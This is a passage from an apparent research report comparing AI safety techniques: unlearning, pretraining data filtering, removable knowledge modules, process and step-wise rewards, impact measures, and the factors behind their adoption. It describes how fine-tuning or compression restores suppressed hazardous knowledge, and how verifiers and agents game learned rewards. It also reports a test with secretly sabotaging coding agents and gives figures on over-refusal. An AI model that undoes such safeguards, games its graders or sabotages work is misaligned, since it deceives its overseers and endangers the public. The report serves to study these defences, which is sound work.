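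They tested RMU on three open models. The table gives scores before and after unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge and also has four options per question.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
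| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

If Zephyr either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the four options, its biology scores imply that it knew about 52% of the answers before unlearning and 8% afterwards. Three older unlearning methods left its biology score at 43.8% or higher and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, and scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but those on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material, fell sharply. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as their ordinary text because training on harmless biology tended to bring back what the model was supposed to forget. As a result, RMU's training data contained little information about which virology to keep. The researchers suggested that a company could serve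 the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### Knowledge that comes back

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained to read answers from the model's internal states did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on two questions. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but a copy treated with an early version of the method was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

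Unlearning held up much worse when later researchers trained the models further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a few dozen steps of adversarial training have consistently undone the best unlearning and safety-training methods. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best last only several hundred steps.

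Fast recovery suggests that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, since a model that had truly lost a subject would have to relearn it. Recovery after harmless training is even better evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used rerouting to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but further training on Wikipedia text soon made the rerouting ineffective. Miscellaneous encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the model all that biology, so the model must have retained it.

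How much this matters depends on who can train the model. Users of a closed model can change its weights only through a fine-tuning service, and Li and colleagues pointed out that the company can repeat the unlearning after each such change, before anyone uses the result. They acknowledged that their method did not deal with relearning in open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the Chinese developer Z.AI and the non-governmental group Concordia AI, adds that a modified copy can spread, so one person with the skill to restore the knowledge can make it available to many others.

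Compression can also unintentionally restore some of the knowledge. To save memory, developers often store each weight of a finished model in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen text, to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn dangerous biology. The model's WMDP biology score fell from 76.3% to 26.0%, then rose to 31.0% after compression. Sadhu and colleagues explain that unlearning spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. They estimate that a typical change is about 0.000002, while the allowed values are at least 0.0008 apart, so rounding erases most of the changes.

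This can't be the whole explanation, because only about a tenth of the lost score came back. A few weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change pushes them across it, and each of those moves by a full step, which may preserve much of the overall effect. The result also varied by model and method. With the same method, Qwen-3-8B recovered nothing in biology, and some other methods left Llama scoring slightly lower after compression. Gradient ascent had also cut Llama's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%, so no developer would have released that model anyway. Sadhu and colleagues did not run RMU. Their experiments are a good reason to test an unlearned model in the form people will use, but further training is the more serious problem.

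### Leaving the text out

Li and colleagues already knew of filtering in 2024, when RMU was introduced, but they objected that users could restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. A year later, it was clear that this objection applied much more strongly to unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They designed a two-stage filter for the pretraining data. The first stage flagged documents that contained enough terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which flagged documents to remove. Running the classifier took less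 than 1% as much computation as training a model.

In practice, they erred on the side of removing too much. For the main part of pretraining, both filtering approaches skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. The two approaches differed only over the last 50 billion tokens, where using the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Even so, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. However, these models performed well below the best models of their size, and a developer that wants its model to excel at biology might notice losses that the tests missed.

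O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Part of the drop in score after unlearning may therefore be lost skill at taking tests. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

Before any tampering, filtering and rerouting worked about equally well. Rerouting did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the second test, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering held up better under further training. The filtered models still showed little dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject, over ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand. Training on harmless material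 did not bring any of the knowledge back.

Filtering did not stop models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Rerouting prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, reasoning that false information would be harder to correct than missing information, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

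Anthropic ran its own test at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The actual scores on WMDP questions were 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, a difference of 2.9 points. Guessing would score 25%, so only the part above that counts as knowledge:

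$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

Assuming again that the model either knew an answer or guessed, it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. RMU also left Zephyr knowing about 8%, but Zephyr had started much higher. Anthropic's test therefore shows that filtering has an effect, but the model it used knew little about weapons even without the filter. The test did not include further training, which Chen and colleagues left to future work.

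They could have made the filter stricter, but they chose a threshold at which none of their tests of harmless ability dropped significantly. They found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduces ability in ordinary chemistry and biology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at classifying artificial test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model was slightly better at the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents.

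Removing words instead of whole documents loses less harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to be bad at medicine but good at biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons. In one version, the model can still read a medical term in the middle of a document but is not trained to predict it. In another, a blank marker replaces the term. With the blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

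### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues listed public statements about filtering harmful content from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. None gave precise details of what and how much the company had removed, how it had done so, or how it had checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use "basic data filtering" for safety. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still found that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered.

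Filtering therefore counts as deployed, but that is weak evidence that it works well. A company could truthfully report that it filters out weapons content and still have a model with extensive knowledge of weapons. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filters seem to work best when they remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well against narrow topics or general traits such as toxicity.

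Companies also have reasons not to filter some subjects heavily. Attackers and defenders of software need much of the same knowledge, and Li and colleagues warned that removing it could hurt both equally. A company that sells coding agents would lose business if its models lacked knowledge of security flaws. Filtering suits virology better, because fewer customers need the details.

### Removable modules

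A filter also produces one model with one set of knowledge. To give approved laboratories a version that knows virology and everyone else a version that doesn't, a company has to pretrain twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposed a way to get both from one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

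GRAM adds a small extra module for each hazardous subject to every layer of the network. A layer's output is the sum of its active parts:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, so four modules give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next word, but the training algorithm directs the resulting changes mainly to the module. Cloud and colleagues introduced this technique, called gradient routing, in 2024. After training, the developer can switch the module off to remove most of the model's virology knowledge.

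In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights of an 800-million-parameter model learned from about half of the batches of hazardous text, although the paper describes those weights as frozen during training on such text. Letting them learn from more of these batches makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but leaves more hazardous knowledge in the model when the module is off.

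Roland and colleagues compare each model with a normal one at an earlier point in its training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as the normal model did 60% of the way through training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on a topic it was supposed to forget, while a model never trained on that topic scored 0.65. Both scores are high because most of what helps to predict a story is ordinary English. The gap between known and forgotten subjects widened in larger models, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker at the top of that range because the two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter model also did better on the virology it was meant to keep than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attribute to its settings.

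GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge roughly as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method in the same test lost most of its effect. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject, about 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has shown that a model with its modules removed would resist an attack that large.

GRAM did clearly better than filtering when labels were missing. When half of the training text had no label, a filter could not remove the hazardous text in that half, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to forget, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so tolerating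 missing labels may be GRAM's main advantage.

A simpler option for the basic task is to pretrain on filtered text and then train a separate adapter for each hazardous subject. In the same experiments, this worked about as well as GRAM and took no more computation, but performance generally suffered when several adapters were on at once.

Anthropic says that GRAM is not in any of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues add that it would take significant engineering and that they don't know whether RLHF or other post-training would blur the separation between modules. The paper came out only in July 2026, so we can't yet infer much about the method's merits from its lack of deployment.

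### The case for unlearning

Unlearning is much easier to revise than a filter, which a company can correct only by pretraining again. Casper and colleagues note that a company may discover that a filter is bad only at the end of a long training run. RMU changes a few layers of a finished model, so a developer could correct it in the next update. RMU also lets a company keep the original model for approved users without paying for a second pretraining run.

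Unlearning's main weakness might be fixed by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has unlearned virology, its outputs contain little virology for the new model to learn, even if the knowledge is still hidden in its weights. The new model could therefore lack knowledge that the existing model only suppresses. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025 and produced models that matched one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that those models had at most 500 million parameters and that the attacks used to test them lasted no more than 500 steps.

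Distillation makes unlearning less attractive because training a new model to imitate the old one takes far more computation than adjusting a few layers, and the developer would have to repeat the training after each revision. Combining the two makes most sense for a company already planning to distil a smaller model, especially one it intends to release with open weights. There is no public sign that any frontier developer has done this.

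Most published attacks on unlearning require changing the model's weights, so the fragility of unlearning is a weaker reason to reject it for closed models. A company could still use RMU as an extra safeguard behind its classifiers. The damage to neighbouring subjects is probably a bigger obstacle, because a model that has lost its knowledge of virology will answer even harmless virology questions badly, whereas a classifier can let them through.

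### When a model can look things up

Both approaches were easier to defend when a chatbot could use only what it had learned in training. Agents now search the web and read papers, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included the relevant text. The developer of a closed model can monitor searches and block some results, but users of an open model can connect any search tool they like.

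O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, a malicious person could find it without the model, so the model adds little danger. This is plausible for a single fact in one abstract, but less convincing for a task that requires finding twenty papers, noticing which of them are wrong and putting the rest together, which an agent could help with.

Background knowledge may still matter for that work. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than other people, and suggest the same may be true of models. If so, a model ignorant of virology would be a poor research assistant to a bioterrorist even if it had full access to the web. They knew of no test that compared an ignorant large model with a knowledgeable one on realistic tasks when both could search.

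For a closed model, the ability to use information it never learned can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a company could train a model without dangerous biology and connect it to a database on the subject only for trusted users. That would give approved laboratories much of what GRAM offers without a new pretraining method, provided the model can make good use of material on a subject left out of its training.

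## The view that they are dormant: techniques taken up again

A stalled technique may have been proposed too early. It may need better models than its inventors had, or it may solve a problem that nobody yet needed to solve. On this view, the lack of deployment so far is weak evidence against a technique, and developers will return to it once models improve or the need arises.

The view is hard to refute, because one can always claim that an unused idea's time has not come. It is easier to test if we ask what blocked a technique and whether anyone took it up again after that changed. How far the revival went also matters, and there are three grades:

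- *New papers*: researchers publish fresh work on the technique.
- *A working system*: a frontier developer builds something with it that performs well.
- *Deployment*: a frontier developer uses it in a model offered to users.

New papers on a technique are weak evidence that it has been revived, since a few enthusiasts can keep publishing on an idea for decades. Of the five techniques, process reward models (PRMs) have come closest to a full revival, at the company that had publicly dropped them.

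### Grading proofs at DeepSeek

DeepSeek reported giving up on process reward models (PRMs) in *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. Ten months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) described how the company had trained a model to write mathematical proofs by having a model grade the argument. The paper gave two reasons for going beyond final answers: many theorems have no final answer to check, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. The second reason had been part of the original case for process supervision.

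The researchers first needed a reliable grader, because models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, writes an analysis of its faults and gives a score. The verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

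This let a verifier that gave a bad proof 0 earn the full reward even if it had made up the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earned little. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but the ratings are not an independent measure because they came from the meta-verifier.

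The last part is the prover, which writes a proof and then grades its own work by the same rules. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the prover's score for itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If the answer is in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
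|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training data. For each new proof, the verifier writes many separate analyses, and the meta-verifier checks the ones that report faults. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

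The finished model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. They required a great deal of computation. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

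DeepSeek's earlier objections to PRMs still applied, but this design avoided some of them. It scored the whole proof, so nobody had to define a step. Automatic labels became good enough once a second model could check the verifier's reasons, whereas an ordinary PRM gives only a number and no reasons to check. DeepSeek had also objected to the resources needed to retrain a reward model, but it accepted this here because it had no answer key to use instead.

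### From the proof model to general models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* followed within days. The main model kept rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. An experimental variant called Speciale, trained only on reasoning data, used the dataset and proof reward from DeepSeekMath-V2. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) offered Speciale through a temporary address, without tool use, until 15 December. By this report's definition, the proof reward was deployed for about two weeks.

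The evidence for later models is indirect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not name the proof reward in its account of post-training, but it describes replacing conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks with the language model itself, which grades answers against rubrics (lists of criteria) and is trained both to answer and to grade. DeepSeekMath-V2 had also used one model to write and to grade. In one V4 test, the developers used self-verification, citing the 2025 paper, to filter informal solutions before an agent turned them into formal proofs. This system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

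For some mathematics tests, the V4 developers also used a prompt that matches the opening of DeepSeekMath-V2's proof-writing prompt almost word for word. Developers often test a model with prompts like those it trained on, so V4 may well have trained on proofs in this format, but the match doesn't prove it. DeepSeek clearly built a working system and briefly deployed it, but it is not publicly known whether DeepSeek used the proof reward to train its current general models.

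### Whether grading a proof is process supervision

DeepSeek arguably returned to process supervision without calling it that. It instructs its verifier to go through the key steps and explain whether each is right. The score depends only on the argument, so a lucky guess gets no credit. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues had wanted rewards to favour sound reasoning in this way.

The opposing argument is that the prover never receives a reward for an individual step. One fatal error gives the whole proof a score of 0, so training discourages its good steps too. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), which credits DeepSeekMath-V2 with introducing meta-verification, criticizes verifiers of this general kind for still ending in coarse verdicts that make poor training signals. The proof is also the finished product, much as code is in programming, and the verifier doesn't grade the working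 that led to it. Its score could therefore be called an outcome reward.

The second argument describes the mechanism better. DeepSeek revived the aim of rewarding sound reasoning and the use of a learned judge, but not the step scores that define a PRM. In this report's terms, it absorbed part of process supervision. A reward that ignores the chain of thought puts no direct pressure on it, which is a benefit for safety, but also gives no assurance that the reasoning in it is sound.

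### Rewards for single steps in 2026

Researchers elsewhere have returned to scoring individual steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, first measured how poorly a single reward for a whole solution fits its steps. In about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. Rewarding only the final answer therefore encourages many wrong steps and discourages many right ones.

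The method gives each problem its own rubric. GPT-5 writes several solutions, then compares the successful ones with the failures to list good moves, common errors and optional extras. During training, a judge model matches each rubric item to a step. The method scores the step relative to the same-numbered step in other attempts and adds that score to the ordinary reward for the final answer. If a right answer contributes +1 to every step and a faulty step scores −1.5, that step's total is −0.5, so training discourages it while still encouraging the rest of the solution.

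Compared with scoring whole answers against a rubric, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The share that got stuck in loops of self-correction, which the whole-answer rubric had encouraged, fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

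Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the two rewards separate removes the incentive to game the rubric. That seems too strong, since a step that fools the judge is still rewarded for it, and more than a quarter of attempts still looped. They also sidestepped DeepSeek's first objection by having their models write numbered steps without the long "thinking" mode, in which it is hardest to say where a step begins. Even with numbered steps, step 3 of one solution may serve quite a different purpose from step 3 of another.

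For agents, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, tried to make part of the judging mechanical. The agent plans its task in stages, and a model translates the plan into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each stage has conditions that should hold when it ends. Lean or Python code checks the conditions it can decide, and a language model judges the rest. The reward for a step is

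$$r = \alpha + w\,\beta, \qquad w = 0.5 \text{ if the task succeeds, } 0.2 \text{ if it fails}$$

where $\alpha$ is +1 for success at the whole task and −1 for failure, and $\beta$ is +1 or −1 for the stage. Steps in a successful attempt therefore earn 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in a failed one earn −0.8 or −1.2. However well an agent games the stage rewards, it can't make failure pay better than success. A separate penalty catches empty rituals, such as running the same test repeatedly so that the judge sees persistence.

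Wang and colleagues use the stage rewards only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least three-quarters do. Extra information helps most when every attempt fails, because an outcome reward then gives them all the same score and the agent learns nothing from it. Across three benchmarks, the trained models outperformed their starting models by an average of 9.89%, which includes any gain that ordinary outcome training would have produced.

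Formal checking works best when the task is formal. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model with a reward from a program verifier, software that checks whether code meets its specification and reports the reasons when it doesn't. The success rate on the DafnyBench benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The verifier's reports allowed the reward to include more information than pass or fail without using a learned judge, which the model might fool. The developers still added an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

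New papers have revived step rewards, but no frontier developer has publicly reported using step-wise rubrics or Lean-checked stage rewards in its main models. Wang's team included researchers at Amazon Web Services, but it trained open Qwen models, as did Xie and colleagues. DeepSeek's use of rubrics in V4 is the closest known practice, but its report does not describe separate rewards for individual steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no changes to well-established post-training algorithms.

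### Impact measures and assistance games

Impact measures have had a smaller revival. Overman and Bayati adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. Their version replaces Q-functions with scores from other models and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. To steer the violation rate towards a chosen target, it raises the penalty's weight after a violation and lowers it slightly after a step without one. In one text adventure game, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same game reward. They describe this as halving, but the drop is about two-fifths.

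This removes the need to train an agent on pointless goals and to guess the weight in advance. But someone has to tell the system when a violation has occurred, which the original penalty did not require. In a programming test where the agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws, the method cut the share of sabotaged patches it accepted from 55% to 5%. Its caution also cut the share of problems solved from 29.0% to 14.3%, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the cautious default.

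Work on assistance games, such as cooperative IRL, has also moved to larger problems. AssistanceZero, from 2025, helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what it should look like. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, far too many for the older exact methods. The system adapts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a neural network, and trains the network to predict the person's actions and the reward. It did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and people needed fewer actions to finish building with its help. This is good evidence that computation was an obstacle and that researchers can reduce it. The goals in Minecraft building are still much narrower than the range of things a chatbot's users might want.

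### What had changed

Better judges are the obvious explanation for DeepSeek's return to grading reasoning. Meta-verification needs a model that can explain a fault in a proof, which the PRMs of 2023 could not do. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, however, that post-training is robust to errors in the reward. It used one model to check answers against rubrics during training and a more trusted one to evaluate the results. If rough judges are good enough, DeepSeek might have succeeded with the ones it had in January 2025. But the paper does not establish which errors cause which results, and an error that a model can exploit every time is more dangerous than scattered mistakes. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, one such error was enough to raise a PRM's reward to its maximum when none of the answers were right.

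Lower computing requirements explain less of why techniques were taken up again. They helped with assistance games and the attainable-utility penalty, where researchers found ways to approximate calculations that had been impractical. But in the proof work, DeepSeek chose a grading method that takes far more computation than checking an answer.

The best explanation for DeepSeek's choice is that it needed to train on proofs. In December 2025, the company was using outcome rewards for reasoning in its main model and the proof reward in Speciale. It used a learned judge where an answer key was not enough, rather than because it had decided that learned judges were better in general. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where no program can decide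 whether an answer is good. They warn that learned judges remain proxies, and that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

However, a new need for a technique doesn't guarantee its revival. Developers now have a practical reason to measure side effects, because agents edit files and send email, but no frontier developer has publicly returned to impact measures. An agent that causes an unnecessary side effect may still finish its task, whereas one that can't write proofs fails at a task its developer wants to sell.

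## What separates the techniques that were adopted

A reason for not adopting one technique explains little if it applies equally to techniques that developers already use. For example, rerouting makes models refuse more harmless requests, but so do some deployed safeguards. It is fairer to score adopted and unadopted techniques on the same factors and see where the two groups differ.

### Six techniques in use

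The evidence of deployment is stronger for some adopted techniques than for others. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) says outright that OpenAI used this method on its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that a two-stage safety classifier system guards Astra. Anthropic also reports using automated filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5 against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons.

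The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists RLHF and constitutional AI among common post-training methods in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which it says mainly describes its members' current practices. Chalkidis quotes Mistral's statement that it trained Mixtral with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Mixtral was not a frontier model, but Meta also used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version was close to the frontier. The evidence that pretraining data filtering was adopted is the vaguest. OpenAI describes Astra's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which leaves unclear whether the filter removed hazardous knowledge.

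Constitutional AI began as a way to make chatbots less evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions because the people comparing its answers had rewarded evasion. In the first stage of their method, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The model repeats this several times with randomly drawn principles, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the final versions. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle. The developer trains the reward model on these picks instead of human judgments of harmlessness, but still uses human judgments of helpfulness.

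Constitutional AI used about ten principles to train models to be harmless, while ordinary RLHF used tens of thousands of human labels. In tests of models with 52 billion parameters, crowdworkers found the models trained this way less harmful than those trained with ordinary RLHF at a given level of helpfulness. The developer could also change the objective without collecting new human labels.

Constitutional AI trains a model on the results of applying the principles without requiring it to learn their text, whereas deliberative alignment teaches it the text. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt and has a reasoning model generate a chain of thought and an answer. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning on the result, so the model has to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that is given the policies. In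 OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request, identifies the cipher as a trick, recalls the policy and refuses.

DPO simplifies RLHF. With the usual KL penalty, the best model is the starting model $\pi_0$ with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) runs this relation backwards and reads the reward off the change in probability:

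$$r(a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for any two answers to one request, so it cancels when the formula for human choices subtracts one reward from the other:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}$$

The developer adjusts the language model directly until this formula fits people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. At $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of $a$ and halving that of $b$ raises the predicted preference for $a$ from 50% to 53%. In the original paper's experiments, the method performed as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well the method works on unfamiliar requests compared with an explicit reward model.

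### The scores

The table scores adopted techniques as they stood when developers took them up, and the others on the evidence gathered since their publication. A technique counts as changeable if a developer can remove or update it without retraining the main model. Rerouting and unlearning score "partly" because the developer can keep serving the original model to approved users. A question mark means nobody has tested the point on a language model. The scores are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

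| Technique | Status | Works on language models as it is | Improves or spares the product | Changeable without retraining | Held up at scale | No cheaper substitute | Immediate need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Adopted | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Adopted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment | Adopted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
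| DPO | Adopted | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Safety classifiers | Adopted | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining data filtering | Adopted | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Process reward models | Reversed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Representation rerouting | Stalled | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Unlearning | Stalled | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
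| Quantilizers | Partly absorbed | Partly | Partly | Yes | ? | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (full method) | Stalled, idea absorbed | No | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| Impact measures | Stalled | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the column on substitutes separates the two groups completely. The column on changing a technique without retraining runs, if anything, the wrong way.

### Fit with existing training

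DPO and cooperative IRL are useful to compare because both can learn from human choices through the same logistic formula. Cooperative IRL also needs parts that a language-model developer doesn't have, while DPO needs nothing new and removes a component. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) sort a wider set of techniques in a similar way. They find that RLHF, AI feedback and interventions on internal states combine easily with the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, fits less well because it assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. But no frontier developer is known to use circuit breaking, which they include among the interventions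 on internal states. Fitting the usual training sequence looks close to necessary for adoption, but it is clearly not enough.

### Cost to the product

Deliberative alignment and rerouting both train the model itself to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained with deliberative alignment, was better than GPT-4o at both refusing malicious prompts and answering harmless ones. Rerouting also made models refuse more malicious prompts, but it carried an alignment tax because they refused more harmless ones too. RLHF made models more useful, so companies would have wanted it even without a safety argument.

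The comparison isn't perfect, since deliberative alignment requires a model that reasons before it answers. Developers also accept more needless refusals when they consider the danger serious enough. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Rerouting increased needless refusals in Llama by about the same amount, though the two tests used different kinds of request. OpenAI released Astra anyway, so over-refusal can't be the only reason companies didn't adopt rerouting, particularly for a narrow subject such as virology.

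### Ease of removal

The use of classifiers and rerouting suggests that developers prefer safeguards they can change. Anthropic could substantially redesign its classifiers without changing Claude. Cunningham and colleagues report that one version needed 50% more computation than the first generation. The next version added a probe in front that takes little compute, and testers found serious weaknesses 43% less often than in the version before. Anthropic can also protect different models differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has broader ones.

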